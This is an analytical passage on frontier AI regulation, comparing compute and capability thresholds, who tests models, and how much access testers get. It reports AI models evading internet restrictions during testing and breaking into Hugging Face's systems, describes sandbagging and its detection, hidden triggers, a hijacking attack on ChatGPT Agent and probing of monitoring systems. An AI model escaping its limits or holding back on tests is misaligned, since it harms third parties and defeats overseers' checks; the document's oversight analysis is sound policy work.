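Executive Order 14409 bases coverage on a model's ability, measured by a cyber benchmark. The director of the NSA sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency and others. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.

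The order describes the benchmarking process as "classified" and allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold itself is also classified. A company can therefore ask about its own model but cannot predict the answer.

To be covered by the framework, a model may also have to be closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, according to reports relayed by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". In September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's combined index of capabilities with 166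 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, while Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A rule for "state-of-the-art" models could therefore cover one or both, depending on the test. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which a cyber benchmark doesn't measure.

Unlike the other thresholds, capability thresholds directly address what governments are worried about. They also have a practical problem that better drafting cannot fix. Officials cannot know whether a model has crossed the threshold until someone tests it, so a rule that requires tests only for models above the threshold needs an earlier test to find them. If the developer runs that first test, coverage depends on how much effort the developer makes. If the state runs it, the state needs access to models that may turn out not to be covered. The order relies on developers to come forward.

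Results near the threshold are also noisy. If the benchmark has 40 independent tasks and the threshold is success on half of them, a model with a true success rate of 45% would still reach it by luck about three times in ten. Officials could reduce this error with more tasks or repeated runs, but testing each model would then take longer.

A fixed capability line also covers more models as the field advances. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months. If officials set the line at the level of today's best model, open-weight models would probably reach it by the middle of next year. Officials would then have to either raise the line, although the ability would be no less dangerous, or test a growing number of models.

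### Where compute and ability come apart

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that training compute predicts a model's abilities. This holds fairly well over short periods. Test scores and training compute are correlated closely enough for Epoch AI to roughly estimate one from the other. But the relationship changes as developers find new ways to get more ability from each operation, and the compute count leaves out some of these methods entirely.

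Developers can make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools, such as a code editor and a web browser, or by letting it use more computation on each answer. A model may work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, or produce a hundred attempts and keep the best. These changes don't add to its training compute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were among the first prominent models that relied on long reasoning before answering. Epoch AI stopped estimating the training compute of such models from their benchmark scores because the extra computation during use had disturbed the relationship between the two. A training compute threshold classifies a model the same way however much computation its users can afford.

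Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. The FRONTIER Act adds up the compute that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but a distilled model is usually a new model with its own training run, so the large model's compute is not counted. The EU does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this closes little of the gap. If a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. A small model that needs 6 × 10^24 for its own training would total 8 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold.

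Ordinary improvements in training have a similar effect. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

Inflection AI's second-generation models show how close such cases can be. The company reported training Inflection-2 with 10^25 operations and said that its successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25, because it outperformed Inflection-2 across a range of benchmarks and Epoch AI assumed that it took at least as much compute. This reasoning would be circular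 for a regulator that uses compute as a stand-in for ability.

Compute thresholds can also cover too much. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, is above the EU's threshold, although far cheaper models have since outperformed it. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's. At that growth rate, the EU's threshold is about two and a half years behind the largest known run, and California's is one year behind.

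### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's most recent detailed list, from mid-2025, contains 33 models that it believes took more than 10^25 operations to train. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Eight more models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, so some of them may also have exceeded 10^26. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, was released after the list.

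The evidence behind the count is thin. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it took only one, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says that its coverage depends on what companies and researchers publish. Developers have all the facts needed to settle the matter, and the EU's notification duty gives the Commission a better source than any outside researcher has.

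Only projections exist for the number of models now above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combined trends up to early 2025 in investment, chip prices and the number of new models. Its middle scenario has about 10 notable models above 10^26 at the start of 2026, about 30 at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Slower investment would lower the 2027 figure to about 10, and a boom would raise it to about 80.

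*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

These figures don't directly show how many models a law would cover. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch AI, which counts training runs, treats them as one model. A law that treats a modified version as a new model would cover more models.

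The number of models above the threshold still matters for a testing body's workload. A state laboratory that needs 30 days with each model and can test two at a time could complete about 24 tests a year. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 20 models cross 10^26 FLOP during 2026, which the laboratory could just manage. From 2027 to 2029, the average would be nearly 70 a year. The government would then have to expand the laboratory, shorten the tests or raise the threshold.

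### Who can move the lines

Epoch AI similarly concludes that a regulator with a compute threshold must either cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. There is also a case for lowering it, because as training becomes more efficient, a model needs fewer operations to gain a dangerous ability. A model that would have required 10^26 operations a few years ago may now require a fifth of that. A good revision rule would let officials raise or lower the threshold, and existing rules differ on this.

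In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi reported that experts and member governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Even if Bertuzzi is wrong that the threshold is outdated, the Commission's hesitation gives companies that expect a higher threshold a reason to put off preparing for the current one.

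Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision, and give at least 180 days' notice of a change.

The bill's criteria could justify a lower threshold than this limit allows. Each threshold should cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold, because more developers can reach it without being at the frontier. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could record that finding but would need Congress to lower the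 threshold. The limit does protect smaller developers from an agency that wants to expand its remit, and it makes the law more predictable for them. Both the figures and the limit may change when the bill is rewritten.

In California, the legislature sets the thresholds, and a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Under the executive order, the NSA director can change the threshold without a vote, a notice period or a published reason. This is the quickest way to keep up with the technology, but it also makes changes the hardest for outsiders to follow.

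### Six models under four rules

Six invented models illustrate the effects of these choices. Alder is a large company's flagship. Birch is a start-up's first model, and Cedar is a large general model that is poor at hacking. Dogwood's developer used an efficient design and a lot of reinforcement learning. Elm is a small model that another company distilled from a larger one, and Fir is an older model still on sale.

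The first rule covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as the EU's presumption does. The second raises that threshold to 10^26. The third adds California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The fourth stands in for the American order and covers any model that solves at least 60 of 100 cyber tasks, a figure chosen only for the example.

| Model | Training operations | Developer's annual revenue | Cyber tasks solved | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 and $500 million | Cyber rule |
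|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | $20 billion | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million | 70 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dogwood | 6 × 10^25 | $20 billion | 75 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Elm | 8 × 10^24 | $200 million | 65 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fir | 2 × 10^25 | $900 million | 20 | Yes | No | No | No |

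The rules cover five, three, two and four models respectively, and only Alder is on every list. The first three lists are nested. The third contains Alder and Cedar, the second adds Birch, and the first adds Dogwood and Fir. These lists would be nested for any set of models, because a model that exceeds 10^26 operations also exceeds 10^25, and an extra condition such as revenue can only remove models from a list. Differences in how two laws count operations could change this only if they changed a model's total by more than a factor of ten.

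The cyber rule covers Alder, Birch, Dogwood and Elm. This list does not contain, and is not contained in, any of the other lists. No compute threshold would produce the same list, because one low enough to include Elm (below 8 × 10^24) would also cover Cedar and Fir. In general, neither a compute list nor a capability list contains the other when one model (here Elm) meets only the capability threshold and another (here Cedar) meets only the compute threshold.

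The difference matters to governments that want to rely on each other's tests. A country with a threshold of 10^26 could ask a country with a threshold of 10^25 for results on every model the first country covers, because the lower threshold covers those models too. A country with the cyber rule could not do this, because neither compute regime would have results on Elm unless officials had designated the model individually, as the EU's rules allow. The country with the cyber rule would in turn have no reason to test Cedar, which both compute regimes cover.

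The lists also change at different times. If Birch's developer earns $600 million next year, Birch joins the third list even though nobody has altered the model. If Dogwood's developer spends another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, Dogwood passes 10^26 and joins the second and third lists at once. If Fir's developer gives it better tools and Fir begins to solve 60 tasks, it joins only the cyber list.

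## Who runs the tests

In the invented example, Aldria's state laboratory and Berrin's developers could set the same model the same tasks and reach different conclusions, because the developers want to sell the model and the laboratory answers to a minister. How far an outsider can trust a tester depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what each side can refuse, and who it reports to.

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Who can refuse what | Reports to |
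|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Developer can skip any test that no law requires | Company management |
| CAISSI, under the US agreements | Government and developer, by agreement | US taxpayers | Either side can decline | Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office |
| UK AISI | Government and developer, by agreement | British taxpayers | Either side can decline | British ministers |
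| Annual auditor, FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer | Developer must supply what the audit reasonably needs | Developer, which publishes a redacted report |
| Verification organisation, FRONTIER Act | Developer, from among government licensees | Developer | Developer must supply what the assessment reasonably needs | Commerce Department and developer, at the same time |
| Auditor, White House Accord | Company | Company | Not stated in the December milestones | Not stated in the December milestones |
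| Embedded assessor | Developer | Depends on the contract | Developer can limit access or end the work | Depends on the contract |

### Developers

Developers test their own models under all of these arrangements, and in some respects they are best placed to do so. Their staff know how the model was trained, can test it throughout training, and can ask the people who built it about odd results. But they also work for a company that loses sales if a test result leads it to delay the release. This incentive can matter even when everyone is honest. For example, a developer that stops after 30 failed attempts at a hacking task can truthfully report that the model never succeeded, although the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

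The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would penalize a developer up to $1 million for each day the violation continues if it knowingly makes an inaccurate statement in its report on a new model. The bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This would deter lying, but a developer could still run a superficial test and describe it accurately.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording on external evaluation in three developers' safety policies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible". Each company judges whether its own condition is met, so a government that relies on these policies gets external testing only when the company wants it.

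A developer's testing can also cause harm. During internal testing this summer, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside tester who saw only the results of OpenAI's evaluations would have learned little about whether the company could run them safely.

### State testing bodies

The American state tester, CAISI, works under agreements with five developers, two since 2024 and three since May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements provide for evaluations before and after release, as well as research. According to NIST's announcement, evaluators from across government may take part, with a task force of national security specialists giving regular feedback. Other agencies may therefore test the models of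 developers that sign with the Commerce Department.

The agreements and the White House's testing framework are voluntary. Semafor reports an industry concern that firms left out of the briefing on the framework may not volunteer because they know too little about it.

UK AISI depends on cooperation in the same way. Its director, Henry de Zoete, described "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about an eighth of the British budget. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 20 models cross 10^26 operations during 2026. If CAISI tested all of them, it would have about $500,000 for each, with nothing left for research or for models already on sale.

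The case for state testers is that they have security clearances and no commercial interest in the results. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what building one requires, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The American agreements support testing in classified environments. A taxpayer-funded laboratory also doesn't lose a client when it reports unfavorable results.

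But a government has its own interests, and events at CAISSI this year show how they can influence the body that runs the tests. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he became director. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments and to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

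CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House in October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

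Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The reports give no example of officials changing a finding, and they rest largely on anonymous sources. The administration's defenders argue that the centre will gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. The critics and the defenders could both be right. Either way, an informal reporting line makes commitments harder to compare, because it appears in no agreement and officials can change it without telling anyone.

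The companies' view of CAISI is less clear. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and has urged officials to preserve its power. That may reflect respect for its work, a preference for a small civilian office over security agencies that could slow a release, or both.

A government that doesn't sell AI models can still have a stake in them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and is fighting the company in court, while Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos, the company's most powerful hacking model, against adversaries. An agency that wants to use a model may weigh its dangers differently from one that doesn't, and the NSA's director also decides which models the executive order covers.

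### Evaluators that developers hire

Europe's rules give the main role outside the developer to private evaluators. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A developer does not need an external evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for the risk in question, or if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

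Each exception depends partly on the developer's own judgment. The developer makes the initial case that its new model is no riskier than the reference model, a claim an outsider might have wanted to check. The exception for a failed search responds to a real shortage of organisations that can test these models well, but it will excuse the most developers when demand for evaluators is highest. Two companies could comply with the Code, one after months of outside testing and the other after failing to find an evaluator.

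American legislators have put more effort into defining the evaluator's independence. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, an annual auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, and a licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether a very large developer's framework and other practices were good enough.

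Suppose a developer's framework lets it release any model that solves fewer than 90 of 100 dangerous tasks. The developer tests a model, finds that it solves 85, and releases it. The auditor would have to report that the developer had complied. The verification organisation could report that a limit of 90 is far too high and recommend a lower one. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether it was adequate.

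Under the bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest but leave a larger one, because they don't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years has $10 million at stake in staying on good terms.

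The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verification organisations to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license them. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. This would give organisations a reason to report problems, which partly offsets their wish to please clients. They might also report trivial problems to protect themselves, and a regulator reading a long list could miss a serious one.

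The bill gives licensed organisations broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, few firms might take on the work, because the damages from one incident could exceed everything they own. But it also removes the risk of lawsuits that makes other professions careful, which leaves loss of the licence as the main sanction. That gives the Under Secretary a great deal of influence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, so political pressure on a state tester could also reach private ones through their licences.

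A very large developer would have to hire a verification organisation starting a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on work, or 90 days after the developer became very large, whichever was later. If no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Congress's audit office would have to report every year on the number of licensees, their independence, and whether they could meet demand. These provisions suggest the sponsors are not sure a market will form.

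A stronger version of the bill could have the Under Secretary assign a licensee to each developer and pay the licensee from an industry-wide levy, so that developers no longer choose and pay their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act already includes a small levy in the form of fees that large developers would pay to cover the cost of their annual registration. Developers would object that an assigned evaluator might work for a competitor next year or know little about their systems. These objections are reasonable, but a right to challenge an assignment could address most of them.

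Anthropic's draft bill also relies on outside organisations and would require them to register. Registration can involve a thorough examination, as licensing would under the FRONTIER Act, or only adding a name to a list. A comparison with another country's scheme has to establish which of these registration involves.

The White House Accord leaves more open. The signatories agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety" (CNA, 2026). By the same date they will announce how they plan to monitor their models for unexpected access to computer systems, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review their compliance. The milestones set no qualifications for the auditor, no rule on conflicts of interest and no minimum scope. One company could hire AI evaluation specialists to test every new model, while another could hire its usual accountants to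 confirm that a monitoring team exists. According to AP, the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the companies' implementation.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the company, usually in its offices, with access like an employee's. Most external evaluators so far have sent tasks to a model and studied the answers. Embedded evaluators can also examine how the company uses and monitors its models internally.

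METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

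The Anthropic result is good evidence that outsiders can find what a capable internal team has missed, but weak evidence about how much remains to be found, because one person looked at part of one system. The OpenAI investigation followed an incident, and its limits came more from its short duration and restricted access than from embedding in general.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to a continuing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Because these are the companies' own promises, the host still decides who comes, what they examine and how long they stay. AP notes more broadly that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with them.

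Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on terms in advance to reduce this dependence. The company would have to give evaluators any relevant information they asked for or a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would work continuously and keep editorial control of their reports. A named senior employee would have to respond to their findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if that failed.

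The paper cites on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, meat production and other industries as a precedent. In most of these industries, though, inspectors work for a public authority and have a legal right of entry. A bank, for example, cannot end an examination because it dislikes the examiner. Embedded AI evaluators depend more on the developer's permission, so the precedent supports working on site better than it supports leaving the arrangement to contracts.

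Embedding can also weaken evaluators' independence. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its problems as its staff do, and may hope to work there. Developers, for their part, worry that evaluators will leave with trade secrets, and Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts to protect developers. Banning evaluators from joining the host company for a year or two could similarly protect the public, although it would shrink an already small pool of experts.

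### Whether outside evaluators can replace the state

Representative Gottheimer, whose bill would have the NSA review new models, holds that outside testers cannot replace the state. Two facts support his view. Governments have classified knowledge that private evaluators lack, and they can pass laws requiring developers to allow testing, whereas a private evaluator has no authority to insist if a developer refuses.

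Supporters of private evaluators can reply that governments could give evaluators security clearances, as they already do for defence contractors. They can also point out that CAISSI can't test every frontier model on $10 million a year, and that several evaluators are harder to silence than one agency. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic, which no state body had done, and its work there did not need secret information.

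Gottheimer's view is therefore more convincing for weapons and cyber attacks than for a company's internal practices. A commitment could assign the questions that depend on classified knowledge to a state laboratory and the rest to licensed evaluators, provided it made clear who was responsible for each part. Otherwise, each tester might assume that the other had done the work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, raised this problem with AP, asking what role government testing plays if the largest companies are encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems or hire evaluators.

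### When one government wants to go first

A state tester can also lose access because another government intervenes. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that the senior official explained it by saying "they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

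A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment to reporters, and the White House did not reply to them, according to Stan. The British government said in a statement, reported in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, that UK AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

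The White House's request may already have had an effect by then. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told the parliamentary committee's chair that nobody outside the United States had access, so Britain had not been singled out. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the exclusion to the request. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, which is consistent with LBC's account but doesn't prove it.

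UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, also in September. If the official was right that Washington reviews every new frontier model first, the Astra test shows that British testers can also test a model before its release when the schedule leaves them time.

The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This argument has some force for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because defenders could repair their systems first and sharing the model with more laboratories creates more places it could leak from. But Britain also has networks to protect, and its experts cannot warn anyone about a model they haven't seen.

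On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the reversal, without confirmation from Trump's representatives or either company. Neither the request nor its withdrawal seems to have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old policy has ended or only paused. Executive Order 14409 still provides for a voluntary US government preview of covered models before any other trusted partner receives them, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains.

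The European Union had a similar experience in June, but with a binding order instead of a request. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later when Washington issued an export control directive. Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain access after the US government changed course. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because the directive was so difficult to comply with. Such an order could also stop a private evaluator with foreign staff from testing a model. It also gives informal requests more weight, because a company that refuses a request knows that an order might follow.

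Neither Britain nor the EU had changed its own commitment. Suppose Aldria asks its companies to withhold new models from foreign laboratories until its own laboratory has had them for 30 days, and Berrin now has a state laboratory that also needs 30 days before release. An Aldrian company that wants to launch in both countries on the same day needs 60 days. If it has planned for 40, Berrin's laboratory gets only 10 days. If Berrin also insists on testing first, a company that answers to both governments cannot comply with both.

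Joint testing means that national institutes don't have to test a model one after another. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Two institutes can share one testing period and compare results while there is still time to repeat a test. But this requires the government with influence over the developer to let the other take part. The American government did so in 2024, though no treaty or law obliged it to do so again.

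## What the testers are allowed to see and do

Two institutes that share a testing period can still learn different things about the same model. If Aldria's laboratory is allowed to retrain the model and Berrin's can only send it questions, a reassuring result from Berrin adds little to Aldria's own findings. A commitment has to specify how far into the model testers can look, which version they get, what tools and computing time they can use, and where the test takes place.

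### Four levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending a model requests and reading its answers. With this access to an unreleased model, testers can find out whether it will carry out a dangerous task when asked, which they could otherwise learn only after the public has the model. Developers can make black-box access much more useful without showing any of the model's internals. They can let testers read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. They can also supply copies trained without refusals, or switch off the screening programs, known as classifiers.

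Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and permission to fine-tune the model. It lets testers measure how likely a rare answer is. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, a tester who can only read answers needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can multiply them to get the answer's probability from a single pass through the model. For an answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 given the tokens before it, the result is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. This figure covers only one exact wording, and the same answer may be worded in thousands of ways. Testers can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether an ability that its refusals had hidden comes back.

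With white-box access, testers also get the activations, which are the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, and the gradients, which show how small changes to the model or its input would alter the output. They can then investigate whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or is holding back, which can produce the same outputs. For example, testers can record activations while the model does its best and while it follows an instruction to fail, train a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and run it during the real test. The classifier may still miss a model that holds back without being told to, because the activations may differ from those it was trained on.

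Testers with access to a model's full weights still cannot tell whether the developer ran twenty tests and reported only the five most flattering. To check that, they need logs, internal reports, training details and conversations with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and ask staff in several departments how they make decisions in practice.

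Access to records is separate from access to the model, and a tester could have it without ever seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues therefore grade model access, information and time separately, and they doubt that one can replace another. For instance, a hidden trigger planted in a model is very hard to find from its answers alone, even for testers who have the whole training dataset.

Two papers published in January 2026 propose scales. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL1 to AL3). Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which describe how much confidence an outsider can place in an audit, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

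| What testers can use | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and written reasoning, with classifiers on or off | AL1 | AAL-1 |
| Scores for possible next tokens | AL2 | AAL-1 |
| Samples or a detailed breakdown of the training data | AL3 | AAL-2 |
| Full activations and gradients | AL3 | AAL-3 |
| Interviews with staff | Not listed | AAL-1 for key staff, AAL-2 across departments |

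The two scales classify access to a model's scores for possible next tokens differently. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include it in a basic audit that they describe as black-box. Two governments that both promised "black-box access" could therefore be promising different things. A commitment that lists the items testers receive would avoid this problem.

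The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe that their three access levels match these three standards, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. They also infer that evaluators should receive versions with the fewest safeguards before release, because the Code requires this for monitoring after release. A developer could accept the requirement for monitoring after release but dispute that it also applies before release.

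### What outside evaluators get

Most outside evaluators work at the lowest level or below it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only the access any customer has. A few got early access to models, usually through an interface that returned answers. Government institutes had begun to receive more, including written reasoning and internal documents.

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators received little technical information, often could not verify it, and had days rather than weeks to work. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This was useful, but much less informative than the results themselves would have been.

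Evaluators have had the most help with testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, along with design details, known weaknesses and scores. Using public information, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had shared more than general descriptions of its training data, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Private arrangements may go further. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI have since given a few evaluators access to staff and records.

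### Which version, and with which safeguards

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so testers who start early may examine a version that differs from the one the public gets. In December, after UK AISI published striking results for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The reply does not contradict the results, because UK AISI was measuring the model's ability and had tested it without its safeguards. But the results do not show how well the released model would resist the same request.

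Testing the finished product can also reveal faults that no test of the model alone would find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two security flaws in the released version. The flaws were in the software around the model, and CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session.

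A commitment should specify which version of the model testers will use to measure its abilities and which they will use to test its safeguards. If it only requires a test "of the model", whoever supplies the copy can choose the version.

### Why a weak test understates risk

The December results came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI had spent five months building and had expected to last longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute planted no route into the network. The models had to take administrative control of a protected part of the network and received no further guidance.

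Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

If UK AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures. With a five-hour limit, both models would have scored zero, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A minister reading the report would have been reassured, even though the models would have been just as dangerous. According to the AISI blog, UK AISI had already shown that raising such limits changes both the measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

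A capability test result is a minimum estimate of what a model can do. UK AISI stressed this about the December results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved those results.

Weak tests are cheaper and more convenient for a company that wants to release its model, so commitments should set a minimum testing effort. For example, testers could have at least the tools that customers will have, and enough computing time that extra hours no longer raise the model's score.

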